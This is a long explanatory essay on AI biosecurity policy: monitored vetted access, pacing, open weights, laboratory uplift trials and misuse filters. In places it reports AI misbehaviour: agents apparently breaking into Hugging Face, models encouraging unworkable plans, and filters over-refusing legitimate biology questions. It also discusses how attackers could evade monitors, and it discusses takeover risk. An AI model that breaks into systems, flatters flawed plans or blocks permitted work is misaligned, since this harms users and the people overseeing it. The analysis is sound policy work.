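*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sets out an early design of this kind. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models. Under the proposal, an AI company would leave the riskiest areas of biology out of the training data and check that the resulting model was weak in them. It would then train a second model on the missing material and sell it separately at perhaps five times the price. Buyers would have to identify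 themselves, for example with a passport. Several AI monitors would screen their questions and the model's answers, and human experts would review the most suspicious. The company would permanently ban anyone the experts caught seeking a weapon and report them to the FBI.

The monitors wouldn't have to be very good. Greenblatt assumes that an attacker needs at least hundreds of answers, much as a struggling beginner needs many hours of an expert's time. To be cautious, suppose that 100 are enough and that the monitors catch each dangerous question only 5% of the time. The chance that they miss all 100 is

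0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

so the company would catch the attacker about 99.4% of the time.

But with more than 200 attackers, one would probably get through. Greenblatt therefore proposes a rule, agreed in advance, that the company must shut down the service or pay for much better monitoring if more than three FBI investigations into attempts to make weapons are open at once.

The calculation has two other weak points. If an attacker needs only 10 good answers, the chance of catching them drops to 40%. Greenblatt doubts that so few answers would help much, but he says he is no biosecurity expert and that this may be a crux. The calculation also depends on each question having an independent 5% chance of detection. If the monitors instead noticed every question from 5% of attackers and none from the rest, the average would be the same, but the company would catch only 5% of attackers, however many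 questions they asked. Greenblatt hopes that bans will keep attackers from finding a reliable way to avoid detection by trial and error. He would check this by having biologists and AI specialists attack the system, and would trust it only if asking roughly 50 varied dangerous questions would very probably get them caught.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes a single service that leaves most answers open to everyone, requires an identity check for moderately risky ones, and reserves the riskiest for people with official biosafety certificates. A filter that screens dual-use questions by their text alone will refuse some honest researchers and help some dishonest people, because it has no information about who is asking. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens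 would affect only 0.85% of queries.

That average is more reassuring for the company than for biologists, who send most of the affected queries. Wybitul acknowledges that some countries don't issue suitable certificates, which could shut out legitimate researchers there, and suggests that companies review those researchers individually. Linking users' names to their questions also creates a risk of surveillance.

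Removing bioweapons knowledge from a model is harder than checking users' identities. Wybitul notes that methods meant to delete it after training often hide it instead. Leaving it out from the beginning should work better, but a strong model might deduce some of the missing knowledge from the biology it did learn, or read it in documents that a user supplies. The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks the risk from supplied documents is limited, because a model can read only so much at once and this cannot make up for weak training in a subject.

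Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted the vetting but not the separation, since the public still uses the same weights as vetted customers.

This approach is probably the most promising of the five for dealing with malicious customers, but it does not address the danger from faster science.

### Slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and lists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI among the signatories. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown,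 and the letter asks for less than many reports implied. thezvi supports them, arguing that companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will be too late or will have to use much worse methods.

A company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) therefore compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, as Amodei had done with classifiers. Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed, in *Coordinated pausing*, that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause together when a model fails.

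In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build AI. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which made him worry that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

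He opposed a pause in 2023 because he didn't see what anyone would do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

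His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

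In November he made the plan more specific. Under the law he now wants, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, but it could use the model for safety work immediately. Regulators would also stop companies from training or releasing models beyond certain capability levels until safety had improved to match. Diario TI notes that he didn't say what those levels should be.

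One camp believes that development is outrunning safety and hopes to preserve open sale by slowing development. Most of its reasons concern loss of control. Slowing down would help with biological risks less directly, by giving companies time to repair their filters and society time to "harden", as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast quoted by Axios. Elon Musk agreed that the industry should pace itself but doubted that research would slow down. He suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would restrict sales without slowing development.

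The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up, and Amodei's own numbers strengthen it. He would like an extra year or two, but Freedom Bunker reports that he puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If American companies slowed down by a year or two and Chinese companies didn't, the Americans would lose their lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's reply that the United States should keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from stealing or imitating American models. These measures would have to slow China by about as much as the Americans slowed themselves, and nobody knows whether they can.

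Countries may find it easier to agree on biology than on AI in general. Amodei is usually sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but he made an exception for biology in his January essay because treaties already ban biological weapons and "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". A deal that covered only safeguards against bioweapons would require China to give up much less than a deal that limited the speed of AI development.

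### Stop

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. When Amodei called for pacing, Häggström took him to mean slowing to about 50 km/h, which would still be far too fast for a driver who cannot see the edge. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised his estimate to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic had announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later models' abilities.

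Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year he hopes for. Even that total overstates the delay, because a company could continue its research with older models during each wait.

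Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Casar said on 30 November that they "have a bill" to do this, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the ban as permanent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the problem for more than two decades, and the campaign group ControlAI also want governments to prevent superintelligence.

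This camp accepts the strong version of the argument, at least about speed. It holds that fast development is unsafe whoever the customers are. Its best reason is that nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for people to lose control of it, and they might not get a second chance. If so, slowing down only delays the disaster unless someone learns in the meantime how to recognize that level of capability.

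Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. Supporters of a ban can answer that an uncontrollable system would be as bad for China as for everyone else, which gives the US and Chinese governments a reason to stop if both believe in the danger. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it decided that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence, even if its rivals copy them, though he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

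A ban on superintelligence would do little about the customers in the original argument. Fable and Astra aren't superintelligent, so companies could keep selling them, and their filters would fail as often as before. A halt to all stronger models would do more, because the help that models give customers would stop growing while companies improved the safeguards. It would also limit how much AI could accelerate dangerous biology. But a halt wouldn't be enough for people who mainly fear a bioweapon made with a model already on sale.

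### Keep access wide

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI, says Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Sacks expects a regulator to create queues for AI models like those at the DMV, the office where Americans get driving licences. He also expects it to protect Anthropic from smaller competitors and hold the United States back while China carries on.

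Kahn is unconvinced. He repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, and notes that the city still has over 3,000 restaurants. Amodei says he tries to write proposals that burden the leading companies and exempt small ones. He also argues that open-weight models only partly spread power, since people still need expensive computers to run them.

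Unlike Sacks, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues mainly that restriction won't last. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are only six to nine months behind the frontier. If anyone will soon be able to download a model as strong as Mythos, a government wastes those months by guarding Mythos. Stimson would use the time to repair software and make networks harder to attack, and it wants many people to have strong models so they can help.

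Stimson applies this argument to cybersecurity, where it is a good one. It is much weaker for biology, where defences take far longer than six months to build. Stimson acknowledges that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The argument that restriction fails anyway does apply to biology. If it is right, vetting only delays the danger, though the delay is still valuable if people use it to build defences.

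Antirez, by contrast, believes that AI could contribute to human extinction. He supports open models because he thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a company that is testing something new, and that one employee with bad intentions could leak a model the company never meant to release. Open models, he argues, arrive later, after testing, when similar abilities have been on sale for a while. He objects above all to a few chief executives making such decisions for everybody, and he wants an international safety organisation with experts from all over the world.

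The risk of leaks is a reason to guard the models inside companies, but it doesn't make a deliberate release safer. Antirez partly answers this objection by agreeing that developers could leave dangerous biology out of open models' training, which brings him close to Greenblatt's design for selling models. Anthropic's position is also closer to his than its critics suggest. In July it declined to sign an industry letter in favour of open weights, but Willison quotes it as saying that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

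Soon after Claude Opus 4 came out in 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He still thought the benefits of releasing them probably outweighed this harm.

Most of those expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he assumes killed about 30 million people. He puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A 0.1% chance would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so to reach his total, the chance would have to be about three times higher or some pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID. He values the harm at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large.

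The deciding benefit for him is a lower risk of AI takeover. Outside researchers can study and alter an open model in ways a company would not allow, and the public gets a better idea of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, mostly through takeover. Among 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release would therefore offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that number by 1 part in 16,000.

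Almost any useful safety research might achieve that, so the conclusion depends heavily on the estimated risk of AI takeover. Somebody who thinks the expected deaths from AI are a thousand times lower would need open release to prevent about 6% of them, which would be hard to achieve with a few extra experiments. Open release could also increase those deaths overall by helping people build dangerous AI faster.

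A reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time and mostly worked with small ones. If small models are enough for the research, developers could release those and withhold the models that help with weapons. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models as the tools improved. He declined to campaign for release because the deaths are much more certain than the benefit. He only advised people who worry about takeover not to campaign against release, and he wanted developers to remove virology from the training data of such models, which he guessed might cut the risk by half or more.

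Greenblatt also said that open release would probably become harmful once models could make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He said the danger from biology would also rise sharply once models could speed up the invention of new weapons. If Amodei is right about how much AI has accelerated AI research since the summer of 2026, the best models may already have passed the 1.5-times threshold. In that case, Greenblatt's argument no longer supports releasing the weights of a model like Fable or Astra, though it could still support releasing weaker ones.

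### What would change their minds

Greenblatt has stated his limits, but most of the others haven't, so the entries in the last column that begin with "presumably" are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | How fast? | Sold to whom? | What evidence would change the holder's mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better safeguards and binding tests | As fast as the tests allow | Anyone, unless a regulator blocks the model | For Amodei, anything that convinced him nobody can build AI safely; he names no test |
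| Keep dangerous knowledge from strangers | No limit | Anyone for most subjects; only identified users for risky biology | For Redwood Research, expert testers who escape the monitors, or more than three open investigations at once |
| Slow down together | Slowly enough for safety work to keep up | Anyone, with safeguards | Presumably, proof that safety has caught up, or that rivals are cheating |
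| Stop | No further towards superintelligence | Anyone, for today's models | Presumably, a reliable way to control a superintelligence, though a permanent ban leaves no room for one |
| Keep access wide | No limit for Sacks; common safety rules for antirez | Anyone, including people who download the weights | For Greenblatt, models that greatly speed up AI research, survive on their own or help to invent new weapons; for Sacks, presumably an attack that restriction would have prevented |

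## What capability tests and controlled trials found

The argument against combining fast development with open sale rests on the premise that frontier models can give dangerous help in biology. Researchers test this mainly by giving models written questions, or by comparing the performance of people who have a model with that of people who have only the internet. Models now beat most virologists on the written questions, but they gave beginners no clear advantage in the one large laboratory trial.

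### Written tests

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the best-known written test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions are about experiments that have gone wrong. A typical question describes what somebody did in the laboratory, often with a photograph, and asks what caused the problem. Richard Moulange, who worked on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that there are often about ten possible answers, of which perhaps one to five are right. A candidate gets the mark only by identifying all the right ones.

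SecureBio gave human experts only questions in subjects where they claimed expertise, and they still averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, scored about 45%. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reports that o3 outscored 94% of the experts. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by spring 2026. Teams of virologists do better than individuals, and Moulange puts the best teams at about 40%. That is below the newest models' scores, but Hindustan Times describes those models as only on a par with such teams.

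Because a partly correct answer earns nothing, these scores exaggerate the differences. Suppose that every question has ten statements to judge true or false, and that mistakes are independent of one another. Someone who judges 86% of statements correctly will get all ten right on

0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22,

or 22% of questions, which is the experts' score. Someone who judges 95% of them correctly will score about 60%, like the newest models. A model that makes 5 mistakes per 100 statements where a virologist makes 14 is clearly better at the test, but it doesn't know three times as much virology.

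The test also leaves out most of what happens in a laboratory. Somebody else has already noticed that the experiment failed, recorded the relevant details in technical language and taken the photograph. A beginner might do none of that. The candidate also doesn't have to carry out the advice, notice when it is wrong or keep an experiment going for weeks. High scores are good evidence that models have knowledge a struggling experimenter needs, but only a trial with people can show whether a beginner can get at that knowledge and use it.

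### Beginners at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy took the written tests, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science and could program, did longer technical tasks, each either with or without models.

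On the Virology Capabilities Test, the beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. Across all the tasks, models raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times "more accurate", which is slightly wrong because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so 5% accuracy means odds of 5 to 95 and 17% means odds of 17 to 83. The odds rose about fourfold, while accuracy a little more than tripled.

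The comparison with experts also favors the beginners, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Every score on the written tests comes from the same ten people.

On one long virology exercise, the models made no clear difference. Beginners scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper behind the exercise, so there was less to look up. The result is less reliable because the participants' instructions left something out and the models refused some requests, but it suggests that part of the models' benefit elsewhere came from finding information quickly. A determined person can also find information without a model, though more slowly.

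In many of the tests, a model working alone did better than a beginner using one. On LAB-Bench, a general biology test, the best model scored 60.5% and beginners with models scored 42.2%. The beginners often ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. So uplift could rise as people become better at using models, even if the models stop improving.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models had little difficulty getting risky information despite safeguards, but this figure counts everyone who gave no sign of difficulty. The participants were also answering exam questions, which a filter may treat very differently from a request for help with a weapon.

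Amazon tested attack planning, which is closer to what an attacker would need. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little scientific training to write plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used a model from the start, a second had only a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

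The graders sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as those of an expert teacher. But the researchers confirmed a meaningful improvement only in the plans for radiological weapons, not biological ones. Amazon's staff ran the study with Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, as part of pre-release testing, so the company had an interest in the result.

Gupta and colleagues also describe an older RAND trial, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model. RAND found no significant difference between the plans, but the models it tested dated from summer 2023. Both studies suggest that expert-level answers do not automatically lead to better plans.

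### Beginners in a laboratory

The main laboratory trial comes from Active Site, a research non-profit. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

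Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tests the models' abilities more than the protected products that customers buy.

Three of the trial's five tasks formed a core sequence that stands in for making a virus from its genetic code. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

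| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The last row represents four people with models and five without.

This trial was unusually careful for AI research. The researchers registered their main measure before participants started, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on medical reporting rules for clinical trials, and Hong and colleagues followed the 2025 version of one set of those rules.

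Companies that sell models have an interest in a finding of little uplift, and leading AI companies set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial. The other funders were Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

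### What "no significant difference" means here

Researchers call a difference significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Chance could easily produce a gap of one person, so the difference between four and five successes is not significant. But this doesn't show that the models had no effect, since two more successes among the people with models would have put that group ahead.

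The trial also had far fewer successes than its designers expected. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. They calculate that, with success rates this low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that a model makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the assumptions behind the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. A figure of 1 would mean that models make no difference, and a figure below 1 would mean that they make success less likely.

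If 12 in 100 beginners would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 17 would succeed with a model, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 31. The same analysis gives a probability of about 85% that models help at all.

This trial is evidence against very large effects, but it does not prove that models are useless to beginners. Amodei has suggested a doubling or tripling. A doubling is well within the trial's interval, but a tripling is outside it, at least for an average beginner doing this kind of work.

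Even if the 1.4-fold effect is real, most of the danger would exist without models, because about seven in ten of the people who succeeded with one would have succeeded anyway. A critic can reply that the other three still matter, and that an average can hide a few people who gain much more.

There are other signs of a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

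Participants with access to the models nevertheless grew less confident over the eight weeks that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial's set-up makes the results hard to apply to a real attacker, and it isn't clear whether they overstate or understate what one could do. The participants had free use of a laboratory already stocked with the right equipment and materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real beginner would have to obtain the laboratory, equipment and materials and combine the tasks. But a real attacker could also take more than eight weeks, study at night and ask other people for help. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the fact that any novices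 succeeded should not be dismissed.

Before this trial, laboratory studies of uplift were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) came out of a pilot with about ten beginners at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, had been working with OpenAI on the use of AI in biology, according to its article *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). The pilot's designers concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how a model changes what people do, rather than test a single yes-or-no question.

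That is sensible advice for a study of ten people, and detailed records have proved valuable. But a company deciding whether to sell a model faces something close to a yes-or-no question, and it can't answer that from a description without a measured effect.

### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

Models that beat virologists on written tests helped beginners little, and many biologists would attribute this to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through repetition and can't easily put into words. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching somebody experienced and then failing many times under supervision. It argues that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so a tool that finds and explains instructions doesn't remove the main obstacle.

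The trial offers some support for this, since participants apparently learned more from a video of somebody's hands than from a chatbot. But the pattern of successes doesn't fit very well. The designers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on touch and a trained eye, yet 55% of the people with only the internet managed it. Far more people failed at assembling DNA, which required choosing the right materials from a long list. That choice is partly a problem of information, and the models often got it wrong.

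In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, the 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' chats, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models often gave wrong advice, and concluded that a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, had already told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

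If poor manual skill was the main problem, a better model would change little and the 2025 result should hold for some time, but each better model removes some of the problem if it was mainly bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the advice became more accurate between the mid-2025 and 2026 models, and they illustrate this with a 2026 model that makes the right choices where an older one made the wrong ones. Torres also thinks that newer models are less likely to invent plausible but false answers.

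However, better written advice does not show that beginners would do better in practice, because written results failed to predict the trial's outcome. A beginner has to ask the right question, supply the right details and then carry out the advice.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Their inability to spot bad advice protects the public less as models give less of it.

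Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warning against treating inexperience as a defence. They argue from SecureBio scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Olvera could accept that some routes are simpler and still doubt that a chatbot teaches even basic skills well. The trial doesn't settle the disagreement, because about half of the untrained people could learn one supposedly delicate skill in eight weeks, but very few could complete the whole sequence.

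SecureBio helped produce much of the more worrying evidence. It built the Virology Capabilities Test, worked with the company Scale AI on the computer-based trial, and helped reanalyse the laboratory trial. These results are therefore less independent of one another than they first appear, though that is no reason to reject any of them.

### Learning to use the models

Part of the gap may come from participants' skill with AI rather than biology. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, although a failing experiment is an obvious thing to photograph for a model that can interpret images. Interviewees for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting this kind of test, noted that people with access to AI often use it less than researchers expect. Most interviewees thought participants should have training or experience with AI if the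 test is meant to find the most a model could do.

Hong and colleagues did give both groups four hours of training. The people who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than those who used them least, which counts against the idea that participants just needed to use them more, though they may have needed to use them more skillfully. One of the trial's senior authors adds in a METR post that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial that starts soon after a release would miss those improvements.

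### People with training

Most uplift studies use beginners, partly because undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit. Moulange thinks this has focused attention on the wrong people. In conversation, he and Wiblin imagine a curve in which the chance of success rises with expertise. People at the bottom will fail however much help they get, while people at the top can succeed without help. A model makes the most difference to those in the middle, such as a scientist with a doctorate who lacks experience in one part of the work.

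Anthropic has run trials in which biologists with doctorates write detailed plans for difficult virology work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. According to Moulange, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little uplift and Claude Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount. Those using Claude Opus 4.5 came close to a limit that Anthropic had set in advance as critical. On one exercise, Anthropic measured the result with Opus 4.5 as 1.97 times the result with the internet alone.

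In the trials that included Mythos, experts with the model worked much faster and produced better plans than experts without it, Hindustan Times reports. Yet every plan contained at least one error that would have made it fail. When an expert proposed something unworkable, the models often encouraged the idea and developed it instead of suggesting an alternative. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, an evaluator noted that Mythos recommended steps "which would actually guarantee failure".

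It is hard to know how reassuring those errors are. A plan with one fatal mistake fails in a paper exercise, but a trained person in a laboratory might notice the failure, find the mistake and try again, perhaps with the model's help. A beginner would be much less likely to recover. Paper exercises don't measure this ability to recover, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained participants.

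These are also Anthropic's tests of its own models. The company has a commercial reason to find little danger, but it has reported growing uplift, which makes the general trend more believable. Outsiders can't easily check the details. Gupta and colleagues note that STREAM compared developers' reports with its own standard and found that none met all the criteria.

Anthropic has also run trials with beginners, and the results contributed to its ASL-3 decision on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so one or two unusually able people could change the result. Such small studies are weak evidence that beginners gain a great deal, though they may be enough to justify a precaution.

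If Moulange is right that trained scientists gain most, the case for vetted access becomes more complicated, because they are also the people most likely to pass a check. Their small number still favours vetting, but a company can't assume that its approved customers need the least monitoring.

A trained scientist with bad intentions could also buy the public version. The filters would then have to stop someone who knows the field and can ask narrow, innocent-looking questions, and a trial with beginners is poor evidence of whether the filters would succeed.

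### The missing trial of current models

No results from a laboratory trial with 2026 models appear to have been published. Active Site planned to finish a follow-up later in 2026. Its first trial used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others of that generation, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the final weeks. Companies have since replaced these models several times. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give "operational support" on others.

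Neither critics nor defenders of open sale can therefore show whether Fable 5.2 or Astra would help an amateur make anything in a laboratory. Defenders can't rely on a result from the summer of 2025, because it is weak evidence about models that give more accurate advice.

The gap is more awkward for the companies because they are selling a new product. They could answer that the most recent trial showed written tests had greatly overstated the danger. That is a fair reason to discount high scores, but one trial doesn't establish how much to discount them, or whether the discount should shrink as models improve.

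Fast development partly explains the gap. A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the first trial, and METR counts four new frontier models released during the trial. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding on its release.

METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from model releases, and using them to check how well the quicker written tests predict real performance. If a trial showed more danger than expected, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model already on sale. This approach would mean accepting some extra risk for a few months, and it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

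Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, according to METR. The first trial cost $1.9 million, a tiny fraction of what these companies spend on building models. But a better trial would have to be larger. By a standard calculation, it would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% in the share who complete the core tasks. Fewer people would be needed if the tasks were easier, or if the trial ran longer and more people succeeded.

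Active Site chose a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Publicly known experiments have not shown whether models can help somebody make a dangerous virus, or produce enough of it for a weapon. Testing either could break the international treaty that bans biological weapons.

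## What records of real use show about safeguards

Participants in the laboratory trial used models with the classifiers switched off, so the trial did not measure how often a protected product gives dangerous help. The closest evidence on that comes from records of what customers have asked for. The fullest public record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes five biology cases. Anthropic says it knows of no other private company that has published evidence of this kind.

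The cases support the premise that safeguards don't stop everything, but Anthropic had not designed its filters to stop most of the work that got through.

### From a blocked question to a banned account

A classifier checks each exchange first, because only software is fast and cheap enough to check them all. It has to classify each one within moments, based mostly on the text of the exchange.

Account monitoring is slower and uses evidence about the account. A question about how a virus spreads is unremarkable from a student, but more suspicious from an account that was opened yesterday under a random name, hides its location and has already sent thousands of related questions. Software can pick out such accounts. Human investigators then read the conversations, try to identify who is behind them and decide whether to ban the user. The company uses what they learn to improve the filters.

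The first of Anthropic's five cases went through all these stages. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make a virus that already infects people spread more easily and escape the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic's investigators looked further and found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

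Investigators can do this only if the company has kept the conversations. Anthropic concludes that providers must retain at least some data to identify misuse, which drug companies with secrets to protect will dislike.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Dangerous questions are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that students and scientists send a company 1 million legitimate biology questions, and that people planning an attack send 10. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate questions raises 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also catches all 10 dangerous questions, only

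10 ÷ (1,000 + 10) ≈ 1%

of its alarms are real.

A real filter would miss some of the 10, and the company can reduce the misses by making the filter stricter. The table compares three settings.

| Setting | Legitimate questions flagged | Dangerous questions missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100 | 4 of 10 | 5.7% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 1 of 10 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 50,000 | None | 0.02% |

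Moving from medium to strict catches one more dangerous question and blocks 49,000 more legitimate ones. Whether that is justified depends on what the one question could lead to and how long a block delays an honest user, which could be anywhere from a minute to a month.

Human review can raise the share of alarms that are real. At the medium setting, reviewers who spend 10 minutes on each alarm need about 168 hours to get through them, or roughly four working weeks for one person. If information about the accounts lets them dismiss 95% of the false alarms and keep all 9 real ones, 50 false alarms remain. The share of real alarms then rises from 0.9% to about 15%, which means about five out of six of the remaining suspects are innocent.

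A company therefore needs much less confidence to block an answer than to ban a user. If every question came from a different user, a company that banned everyone its medium filter flagged would ban more than 100 honest users for each dangerous one.

Companies publish few of the numbers needed to do this calculation with real data. Anthropic's misuse report contains no error rates for the company's biology filters. OpenAI's refusal rates for Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 come from exam questions and don't separate refusals that prevent harm from those that only hinder users.

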